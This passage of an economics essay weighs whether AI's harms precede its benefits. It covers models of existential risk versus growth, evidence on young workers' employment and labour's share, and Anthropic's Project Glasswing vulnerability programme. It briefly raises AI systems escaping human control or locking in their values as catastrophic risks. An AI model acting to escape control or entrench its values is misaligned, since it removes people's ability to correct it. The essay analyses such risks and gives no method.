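Their main result avoids this by assuming that a planner always sets safety spending at the best level. Real governments seem far from that level. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death, which implies a value of about $10 million per life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, or about 5% of GDP a year for 20 years. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing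 AI risk is worthwhile, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, about 3,000 times Fist and colleagues' estimate for technical safety research. Even if their estimate misses a great deal of what companies spend, growth hasn't yet led to anything like the safety spending that the theory predicts.

Rivalry may be one reason. In a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter argued that countries build dangerous technology because they fear a competitor will get ahead, and that they will keep fearing this however rich they become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises a problem specific to AI. If powerful AI systems come to run the economy, and their values become fixed before anyone recognises that growth is adding to the risk, nobody may be able to spend more on safety later.

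### When speed adds to the risk

To model transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also multiply the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of years needed for the same progress, so it multiplies the cumulative risk by 2^(ζ−1). The table applies this to the running example, with safety policy held constant.

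| ζ | What it means | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the danger comes from technologies that already exist | 25.9% | 13.9% | 7.2% |
| 1 | each new experiment carries a fixed risk | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 2 | experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once | 7.2% | 13.9% | 25.9% |

A value above 1 seems plausible for AI. If five companies release powerful new models in the same month, evaluators have less time for each one, and people may struggle to tell which model caused a problem. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the paper, says people should outrun risk, but also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth raises transition risk in cases like this.

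Good policy can change the result. Once society is spending on safety, faster progress lowers total risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. This works because one safety measure can cover several experiments. A city that monitors its wastewater for new viruses gets the same protection whether two nearby laboratories are doing risky work or ten. Protective equipment doesn't offer this shared protection, because each laboratory has to buy its own. Testing an AI model looks more like the equipment, because evaluators have to test each new model separately. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this part of their work is "in no sense a thorough study".

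### Keeping small groups behind

Speed could also favour defenders over attackers. Clancy (2024) reasons in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that most people don't want to cause mass death, so those who do usually have to work in small groups. Large organisations can afford new technologies while they are still expensive. For example, companies with thousands of employees developed the mRNA Covid-19 vaccines, and no terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon.

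In his model, technological capabilities grow by a fraction *g* each year. Large organisations can use a new capability immediately, and small groups get it *T* years later. A share *s* of capabilities helps defence and a share *o* helps attack, and only small groups attack. The ratio of defensive capabilities to the offensive ones that attackers can use is then

(*s*/*o*)(1 + *g*)^*T*

Faster progress raises this ratio, because being *T* years behind means missing more. That is true even if science produces far more ways to attack than to defend. Clancy doesn't give a value for *T*, but he thinks discoveries have usually taken about 20 years to become technologies. If *T* is 20, the factor (1 + *g*)^*T* is about 1.49 at 2% growth and 2.19 at 4%.

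AI could weaken this advantage by helping small groups do what only large ones could do before. If it gives them a fraction *x* of the capabilities they lack, the factor becomes 1/(*x* + (1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)^*T*). (Clancy's printed formula has a 1 in place of the first *x*, which doesn't follow from his definitions.)

| What small groups can use | Factor at 2% growth | Factor at 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
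| only capabilities at least 20 years old | 1.49 | 2.19 |
| those, plus half of the newer ones | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| everything | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20-year lag at 2% growth, 10-year lag at 4% | 1.49 | 1.48 |

The last row is an addition to Clancy's cases. If whatever doubles the pace of progress also halves the lag before small groups catch up, defenders gain nothing from the faster pace. AI prices suggest that this lag may already be much shorter than 20 years. If it were two years and four months, the adaptation buffer calculated earlier, the factor would be only 1.05 at 2% growth and 1.10 at 4%.

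The ratio also treats a defence as working everywhere from the day a large organisation has it, which was not true of the PHP2Shell fix.

Clancy's main calculation is less favourable to speed. It covers engineered pandemics but not AI systems that escape human control. He assumes that faster science brings forward the start of a "time of perils" but not its end, which comes from some outside change such as transformative AI. A year of extra progress therefore adds a year of danger. To offset this, the extra progress would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by about 2%, but he estimates that a year of science cuts ordinary mortality risks by only about 0.26%.

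If Clancy leaves out extinction, faster science is clearly worthwhile for its effects on health and incomes. If he includes it, the answer depends on whose forecasts he uses. In a large forecasting tournament, answers from biosecurity and other specialists imply a yearly extinction risk of about 0.023% during the time of perils, while those from superforecasters, who have a strong record on short-term questions, imply 0.00016%. With the specialists' figure, faster science isn't worth the risk for anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than 100 to 500 years of present-day wellbeing. With the superforecasters' figure, that threshold rises to 20,000 to 100,000 years. Clancy trusts the superforecasters more and puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6%, though he admits that the losses in that case could outweigh the gains in all the others.

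He also considers whether science could end the time of perils. The specialists' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity will rise from 0.18% in the 2020s to 0.41% by mid-century, then fall to 0.13%. Scientists do respond quickly to a crisis. About one in 20 new papers after May 2020 were related to Covid-19. If research like this brings the risk down, speeding it up shortens the danger, although those scientists were responding to a pandemic that had already started.

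### The cost of delay in lives

The delay before AI's benefits arrive also harms people who die waiting for a cure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which is ordinary mortality. In a passage quoted in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), Bostrom writes that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Counting only people alive now, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

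A simplified example shows why. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose that superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone and otherwise ends death from disease and old age. Launching it now saves 6.4 billion people on average. If a year of safety work would cut the risk to 19%, waiting is better, because 7.94 billion people would still be alive at launch and an average of 6.43 billion of them would survive. If the year would cut the risk only to 19.5%, the average is 6.39 billion and waiting is worse. Waiting a year saves more people only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. McAleese's guess is one point a year, and on that guess even people who care only about those now alive should wait.

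The result depends heavily on what AI would cure. If AI brought forward only the medical advances that Fist and colleagues list, a year's delay would lead to about 3.6 million deaths, and a reduction in risk of less than 0.05 percentage points would be enough to justify it.

Bostrom's own models also allow for safety progress, a better quality of life afterwards and people who value the near future more. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier date, presumably because people who are already ill can't wait. The best strategy is often "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in the words of the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Developers would move quickly until they had the capability, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. That makes sense if researchers learn much more about safety in a month with the finished system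 than in a year without it. However, companies would have to pause when they had the most to gain by continuing.

### How much risk is prosperity worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how income affects the risk people should accept from AI. In his example, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity, numbers he made up to illustrate the trade-off. Americans currently value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their yearly consumption. The yearly cost of the risk is therefore about 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, they value a year of life at a larger multiple of their consumption, and they should stop using the AI once that multiple reaches ten.

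| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1.5, the value Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, Jones's formula implies that people should stop after about eight years, having taken a total risk of 8%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss is 12% and people should stop at once in every row of the table. When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth would justify only a small risk, because wellbeing has an upper limit.

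Longer lives are the exception to diminishing returns, because another year of good health is worth about as much as the one before, while a second car adds less than the first. If every year counted equally, someone who expects to live 40 more years would break even on a gamble with a 50% risk of immediate death and a 50% chance of living 80 more. Jones finds that people might accept large existential risks for medical gains of this kind, even if they care a lot about the future.

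The model covers how far to go with AI but not how fast, because all the growth and risk arrive at once. Adding time makes the results more fragile. *The AI Dilemma* is a forum post that extends the model. Its author found a coding error in August 2025, and the corrected code showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### Future people and foregone cures

Bostrom's case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who already exist. When he posted the paper online, he warned that it set aside the question of which date would minimise existential risk. In reply to a reader, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct.

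If catastrophe would also prevent 800 billion future lives, the break-even point in the surgery example falls from 0.6 percentage points to about 0.006, and almost any useful safety work justifies a year's delay. Some people reject this way of counting because it makes the 8 billion people alive today nearly irrelevant. But concern for future people is a reason to hurry when the danger is a state risk that society can leave behind, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

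Others object that failing to provide a benefit isn't the same as doing harm. A scientist who retires a year before finding a cure for cancer hasn't wronged patients the way a factory that gives people cancer has. Supporters of speed reply that a legal pause is more like forcing a surgeon to stop operating. That seems fair when a treatment is ready and the law keeps it from patients, but it is weaker when the treatment is only a hope. Whether or not delay counts as harm, a government choosing between policies has to consider the deaths from going slower as well as those from going faster.

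The distinction also complicates the surgery analogy, because a patient can refuse an operation, but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that a company on another continent has decided to build. Haggstrom is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

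## Have job losses come before the productivity gains?

The four positions differ on what to do if AI's harms come before its benefits. Economists now have about four years of data since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so they can begin to check whether job losses have come before productivity gains.

American employment as a whole shows no sign of mass displacement, so if AI is putting people out of work, they are too few to affect the totals. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when economists had expected a rise of 86,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment also fell, to 4%, because the labour force shrank by 178,000. The economist Dean Baker noted that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which is enough to hold unemployment steady when net immigration is close to zero.

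### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, think they may have found such a group. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample included 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or help with, and divided them into five groups.

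Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no economy-wide displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89% of its starting level instead of 110%), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

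Employers hired fewer of these young people, but few lost a job they already had. Young people became less likely to leave or be dismissed in both kinds of occupation, and the drop was at least as large where exposure was highest. The harm is easy to overlook because people who never get a first job don't appear in layoff announcements. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

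Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, its effect on total employment would be small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two more exposed groups in November 2022. A difference of 21 percentage points among those workers comes to at most 1.2% of all jobs at these firms.

Some details do point towards AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its model Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude mostly does the task, and this relationship weakens steadily with age. Occupations where Claude mostly helps show no such decline. The drop was also steepest in the states with the most Claude use per person, at about 19% for the most exposed fifth. Those states may well have other things in common, such as a large technology industry.

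Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and don't show how much of the change AI caused. Education is the biggest complication. In the firms they could follow from 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrank to 9 points. The smaller figure is better if graduates were struggling for separate reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

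The pandemic had also distorted the comparison before ChatGPT existed. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss, complete by November 2022, only reversed the earlier gain. The remaining 17 are harder to attribute to the pandemic.

The gap is also much smaller in national survey data. In the American Community Survey, young people in the most exposed jobs fell about 2 points behind between 2022 and 2024, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. The two sources nearly match in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm. If young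 people found similar jobs at small firms outside the sample, the 19% figure overstates what they lost.

### Interest rates and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT launched, and had raised them by more than five percentage points by the summer of 2023. New workers usually suffer most when hiring slows, as Axios explains in *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) challenges the view that AI caused the drop in hiring, because hiring in occupations exposed to AI started to fall after the Fed acted but before ChatGPT launched. Both researchers work for Google, which sells AI and has an interest in the answer, but the timing counts against the AI explanation regardless of their employer.

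Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the idea by adjusting for estimates of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, and the result barely changed. The test is limited because the estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss how higher rates affected office jobs. Later data are more persuasive, because the gap for young workers kept widening after interest rates stopped rising and then fell.

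The timing also changes when researchers compare jobs within the same firm. SIEPR notes that the decline then doesn't become notable until 2024, when models were much better and far more people used them. In a reply on interest rates, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reported that this later decline was still growing in October 2025. But by August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found that their within-firm estimates changed noticeably depending on how they prepared the data. Something other than AI probably started the slump in 2022, but AI is a better candidate for what has prolonged it.

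Remote work could also explain the fall in early-career hiring. New employees learn less on the job when their colleagues are at home, so a firm that goes remote has less reason to hire beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The share of hires going to people early in their careers fell 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries, according to Fortune (2026). The occupations most exposed to AI are often ones people can do from home, so a researcher who looks only at AI may blame it for the effects of remote work. When Lambert and Schindler accounted for remote work, the link between AI exposure and lower hiring weakened considerably.

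Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with the ADP data and still found that exposure to AI predicted fewer junior hires. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that can't easily be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements rather than ADP data, and the two teams measured seniority differently.

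Remote work and AI may also be two stages of one process. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming suggests that the pandemic separated junior jobs into routine, machine-readable pieces. A manager who has learned to send a junior analyst written instructions and get a spreadsheet back can send the same instructions to a chatbot. If Deming is right, there may be no clear way to divide the decline between the two causes.

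### Workers and firms that use AI

Unemployment figures appear to contradict the payroll records. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed, according to SIEPR. In July, Anthropic economist Peter McCrory also found no relative rise in unemployment among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates, Fortune (2026) reports.

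Both sets of figures can be right. American statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count towards any occupation's rate. Unemployment among recent graduates rose 1.6 percentage points in three years, to 5.6% in early 2026. A fall in hiring would show up first among recent graduates, but so would an ordinary slowdown.

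Studies of people who use AI have found little harm so far. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked data on Danish workers' use of AI to their employers. They found that people had reorganised their tasks and time, but that AI had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. This is a more direct test than comparing occupations by what AI could do in theory. But their study dates from 2025, so it doesn't cover the following year, when the American shortfall grew from 15% to 19%.

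In the United States, a study from the payments company Ramp found that employment at firms grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, and that the firms spending most on AI per employee accounted for the increase. This doesn't show that AI created 10% more jobs, because firms that expect to grow have more reason to buy new software, and firms that grow because of AI may take customers from rivals that then shrink. In a hypothetical market of two firms with 100 employees each, the one with AI could grow to 110 while the other shrank to 85. A study of adopters would find 10% growth even though the market had lost 5 jobs.

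Most firms report neither harm nor benefit. In the Census Bureau's survey, only 5% say AI has affected their employment, and as many of those report job gains as job losses. Four fifths of the executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta say AI has not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. These results are hard to reconcile with Gartner's finding that 80% of the companies it surveyed had cut their workforces, unless its sample was unusual or many of the cuts had other causes.

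Measures of exposure can also be a poor guide to job losses. Anthropic cites a well-known attempt to identify jobs that companies might move abroad. It classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later employment in most of them had grown healthily.

### Productivity is rising and pay is lagging

American productivity has been growing quite fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The bureau's first estimate was 3.6%. A single quarter is a poor guide, though, and productivity was up 2.4% from a year earlier.

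US labor productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. This is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. This period also includes three years before ChatGPT was released.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Fed Chair Kevin Warsh expect an AI productivity boom soon. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far largely predate AI. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) attributes the gains to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting after firms hired too many people in the pandemic, and capital spending.

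A rough calculation supports Daco. Economists at Anthropic estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14% of the work in the economy and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. They put the productivity gain on that work at 35% to 57%. Since labour earns about 60% of income in their model, AI would have made the economy only about 0.3% more efficient in total. Output per worker might be up by about 0.7% once firms had added equipment to match. Their estimate of AI use is conservative, but even if use were much higher, other causes would explain most of the recent growth.

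Spending on data centres adds less to GDP than its size suggests. Net imports of large computers reached an annual pace of $450 billion in 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. The price of an imported server is added to GDP as investment and subtracted as an import, so buying it adds nothing. The server raises GDP only when people use it to produce something.

As the productivity J-curve implies, some of AI's benefits may already exist without showing up in the statistics. But a strong productivity figure isn't evidence that AI firms have reached the rising part of the curve, because older improvements could produce the same figure.

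Workers have received little of the growth. Their share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. After inflation, hourly pay rose by 0.7% over the year, while productivity rose by 2.4%. Someone who earns $60,000 would have about $1,000 a year more if real pay had kept up with productivity. Oil prices account for part of the difference, because they raised the cost of living more than the price of what American businesses sell. They can't account for all of it, because non-financial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7% over the year, while their labour cost per unit fell by 0.8%.

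### Engels' pause

Pay lagged behind productivity for much longer during the British industrial revolution, in a period called the Engels' pause. The economic historian Robert Allen named it in 2009 after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. The table gives Allen's figures, which draw on other historians' estimates of output and wages.

| Period in Britain | Rise in output per worker | Rise in real wages |
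|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

In the first period, output per worker grew by about 0.6% a year and wages by about 0.2%. In the second, wages grew faster than output per worker. Historians still disagree about the prices used to calculate the early wage figures, and some series show wages rising sooner.

Allen argues that the new machines made capital more valuable when it was scarce. Profits rose, and capital owners reinvested much of the money in more machines and factories. By the middle of the century there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity. On this account, the high profits helped end the pause.

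In the electric factory, by contrast, productivity was slow to rise, so there was little extra income. Britain before 1840 had extra income, but most of it went to owners of capital. A displaced worker is no better off in either case, but the remedy differs. Faster reorganisation brings delayed gains sooner, but it may do nothing for workers if the gains have already arrived and gone to somebody else.

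The American figures for 2026 look more like Engels' pause. Productivity is growing, labour's share is at a record low, and real pay rose about three tenths as fast as productivity over the year, close to the British ratio before 1840. But one year is very weak evidence compared with sixty, and the figures cover the whole economy rather than isolating AI's effects. If Daco is right, most of AI's gains haven't arrived yet, and workers are missing out on gains from older sources. AI's benefits would then start to arrive when employers were already keeping most of the growth.

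The first gains from AI have gone to a few large technology companies, but that may not last. Daco notes that the same happened in the 1990s. Cheaper software then spread through the economy, and wages rose within years rather than generations. He sees no guarantee that this will happen as quickly with AI.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, models what might come next for the American economy under three sets of assumptions. In the model, AI can do tasks in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62% of workers. AI replaces people on some tasks and assists them on others. Displaced workers have to look for work, mostly in jobs such as construction or care, and finding it takes time.

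| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that use AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
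| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Without AI, growth would be 2%, unemployment 3.8% and labour's share 60%. That share is a conventional figure for the whole economy, so it isn't comparable with the bureau's 52.7%. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say none can be ruled out today. They also asked nearly 11,000 American adults what they expected AI to do, and the median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario.

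All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and barely diverge before the end of 2027, so today's calm labour market fits the extreme scenario as well as the modest one. After that, growth and unemployment rise together. Job losses don't come years before output growth in any scenario, but this follows from the model's assumption that a task becomes more productive as soon as AI takes it over. The model leaves out the years a firm may spend reorganising and the possibility that executives cut staff in the hope of software that doesn't work yet. It also leaves out the fall in spending when people lose their jobs, which could make unemployment worse. We can therefore use the model to study gains that don't reach workers, but not to find out whether job losses will come first.

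The extreme scenario amounts to an Engels' pause that takes less than four years. GDP is almost a third higher than it would have been without AI, yet total labour income is only 0.5% higher, while income from capital is 81% higher. Cognitive workers, such as accountants, earn 31% less in total as a group, counting those without jobs. The total for all other workers, such as electricians, rises by nearly the same amount.

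Much as in Allen's explanation, how much workers gain in the model depends on how easily the economy can add capital, which for AI largely means computing equipment. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9% below its path without AI if capital is slow to expand, about 10% above it under the main assumption, and 30% above it if capital is unlimited at a constant cost. The heavy spending on data centres may therefore eventually raise wages, even though for now it mostly adds to imports.

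### The data that would decide

Unemployment alone could be a misleading measure of AI's harm to workers, because the same amount of automation could mainly lower pay or mainly raise unemployment, depending on how quickly wages adjust. If wages in the extreme scenario adjusted instantly, cognitive workers' pay would fall by 42% and their unemployment rate would be only 2.6%. If wages hardly adjusted, their pay would be slightly higher than without AI and 24% of them would be unemployed. The ADP records, in which hiring has changed and base pay hasn't, are closer to the second case.

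Korinek and colleagues think statisticians could measure most of what separates the scenarios: how much work AI can do, how much of that work people use it for, how much time it saves, and how long displaced workers take to find another job. Growth would eventually make it obvious which scenario is happening, at least for the larger ones. In the substantial scenario, growth would be 5.4%, higher than in the best year of the dot-com boom (4.7% in 1999). The modest scenario adds only 0.4 percentage points to growth, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

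National productivity and labour-share figures combine firms that rely heavily on AI with all other firms. Economists would need to compare industries to find out whether AI's gains are late or have arrived but not been shared with workers. If the AI-reliant firms cut hiring while their output per hour stays flat, the harm has come first. If their output per hour rises quickly but wages don't, the benefit has arrived and the owners have kept it.

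Settling the dispute about young workers would also require better records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like frequent data on every employer's staff by age and occupation, which would show whether young people missing from the payrolls of ADP's clients have found similar work elsewhere. Researchers would also need to know which firms use AI, and they can't learn this from ADP's records because the firms are anonymous.

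Anton Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are growing, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Other economic shocks could hide the early signs. A recession in 2027, for example, would reduce graduate hiring regardless of AI's effect, and would make the payroll evidence harder to interpret, much as the rise in interest rates did in 2022.

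## Do attackers benefit before defenders?

It is easier to tell whether harms or benefits came first in computer security than in the labour market, because programmers record when flaws are reported and fixed. Records from 2026 suggest that AI soon helped defenders who control their own software. Defenders who depend on other people's fixes have had to wait, in some cases until attackers could get similar tools.

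### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Several people have to act before a software flaw stops being dangerous. Someone finds it, and someone checks that it is real, judges how serious it is, and reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The maintainers write, test and release a patch, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit that works on someone who hasn't updated yet.

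AI speeds up finding flaws more than patching them or installing the patches, because a computer can do nearly all of the finding. A model can read code nonstop, guess where it might fail and test each guess on a private copy. Epoch AI looked at flaws disclosed by 21 large software organisations and thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of a recent spike in published flaws. Maintainers can also use AI to draft a patch, but they still have to make sure it doesn't break anything that depends on the old code. A hospital may then have to take a system offline to install the patch.

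In an invented example, finding a flaw takes 60 days, checking and reporting it takes 10, patching takes 30 and installing the patch takes 60, so users are safe after 160 days. An attacker who starts on the same day needs 60 days to find the flaw and 10 to write an exploit, which leaves users exposed for 90 days. If AI makes finding flaws and writing exploits ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the attacker is ready on day 7 and users are safe on day 106. Users are safe 54 days sooner than before, but they are exposed for 99 days instead of 90.

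If defenders got the AI 99 days before attackers did, the exposure would disappear. Staged access is an attempt to create such a head start.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this on a large scale in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, a post by Anthropic staff (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), describes the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as the first that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other developers to match the model soon, and thought that nobody yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It therefore gave the model to about 50 partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. These partners build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can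 read and reuse, and which volunteers often maintain.

At first, partners had to keep what they found inside the programme. Some had asked for this because they feared that publicity would make them targets. In May, Anthropic let them share findings more widely, after lawmakers and others argued that the secrecy could put smaller organisations at a disadvantage (Quartz, 2026). The programme later took in about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In October, Anthropic merged it with a scheme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

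*Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on 22 May, gave the first results. Partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

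In open-source software, the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be as serious as the model had rated them. If the rest were similar, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

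Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were recent, and its policy gave maintainers 90 days. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. And many maintainers had more work than they could handle, partly because other people were sending them worthless AI-written reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, though this presumably counts only the flaws already fixed, which would leave out the slowest ones.

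Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers used a less capable Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to open-source maintainers, who had patched 97 of them, according to dashboard figures that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The comparison is rough because the flaws may have differed in difficulty, but it suggests that much of the delay comes from handing a flaw over to somebody else, which a company fixing its own code doesn't have to do.

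### 217 fixes or 629?

In November, the security firm VulnCheck concluded that the project was failing. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, or about 0.6%, and found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

Both numbers in that ratio are misleading. The 37,966 are "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. Maintainers can't fix the ones that nobody has reported to them. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the 217 counts only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's newest dashboard figures (2026) show 629 patched flaws.

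| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Neither count includes most of what the partners did. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes its own software, the fix doesn't appear in the ledger. Mozilla's 271 fixes in a single version of Firefox already exceed VulnCheck's total for the whole project. Many reports were also still within their 90 days. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic had added more than 60% of the ledger's entries in the previous eight weeks.

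The evidence that maintainers are overloaded is also strong. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports would still have lacked a patch more than five months later. Some were duplicates or false alarms, so the real backlog is smaller. More than a quarter of all reports had received no reply from maintainers. In mid-November, Anthropic admitted that it had not yet published some serious flaws that had passed the 90-day deadline.

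Anthropic has also moved some of the checking onto maintainers. By November it had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly, without review by an outside firm. Kovacs (2026) explains in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that, since October, a service called OSS Scanner has sent unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that 19 of the first 34 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. The other nine were awaiting a verdict, so Stenberg had rejected about three quarters of those he had decided on.

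That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of findings are real. But that figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, a sixth of all candidates, and it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. One project's experience is also a small sample. Still, a maintainer cares about the share of reports worth acting on, which can be much lower than the share that are technically correct.

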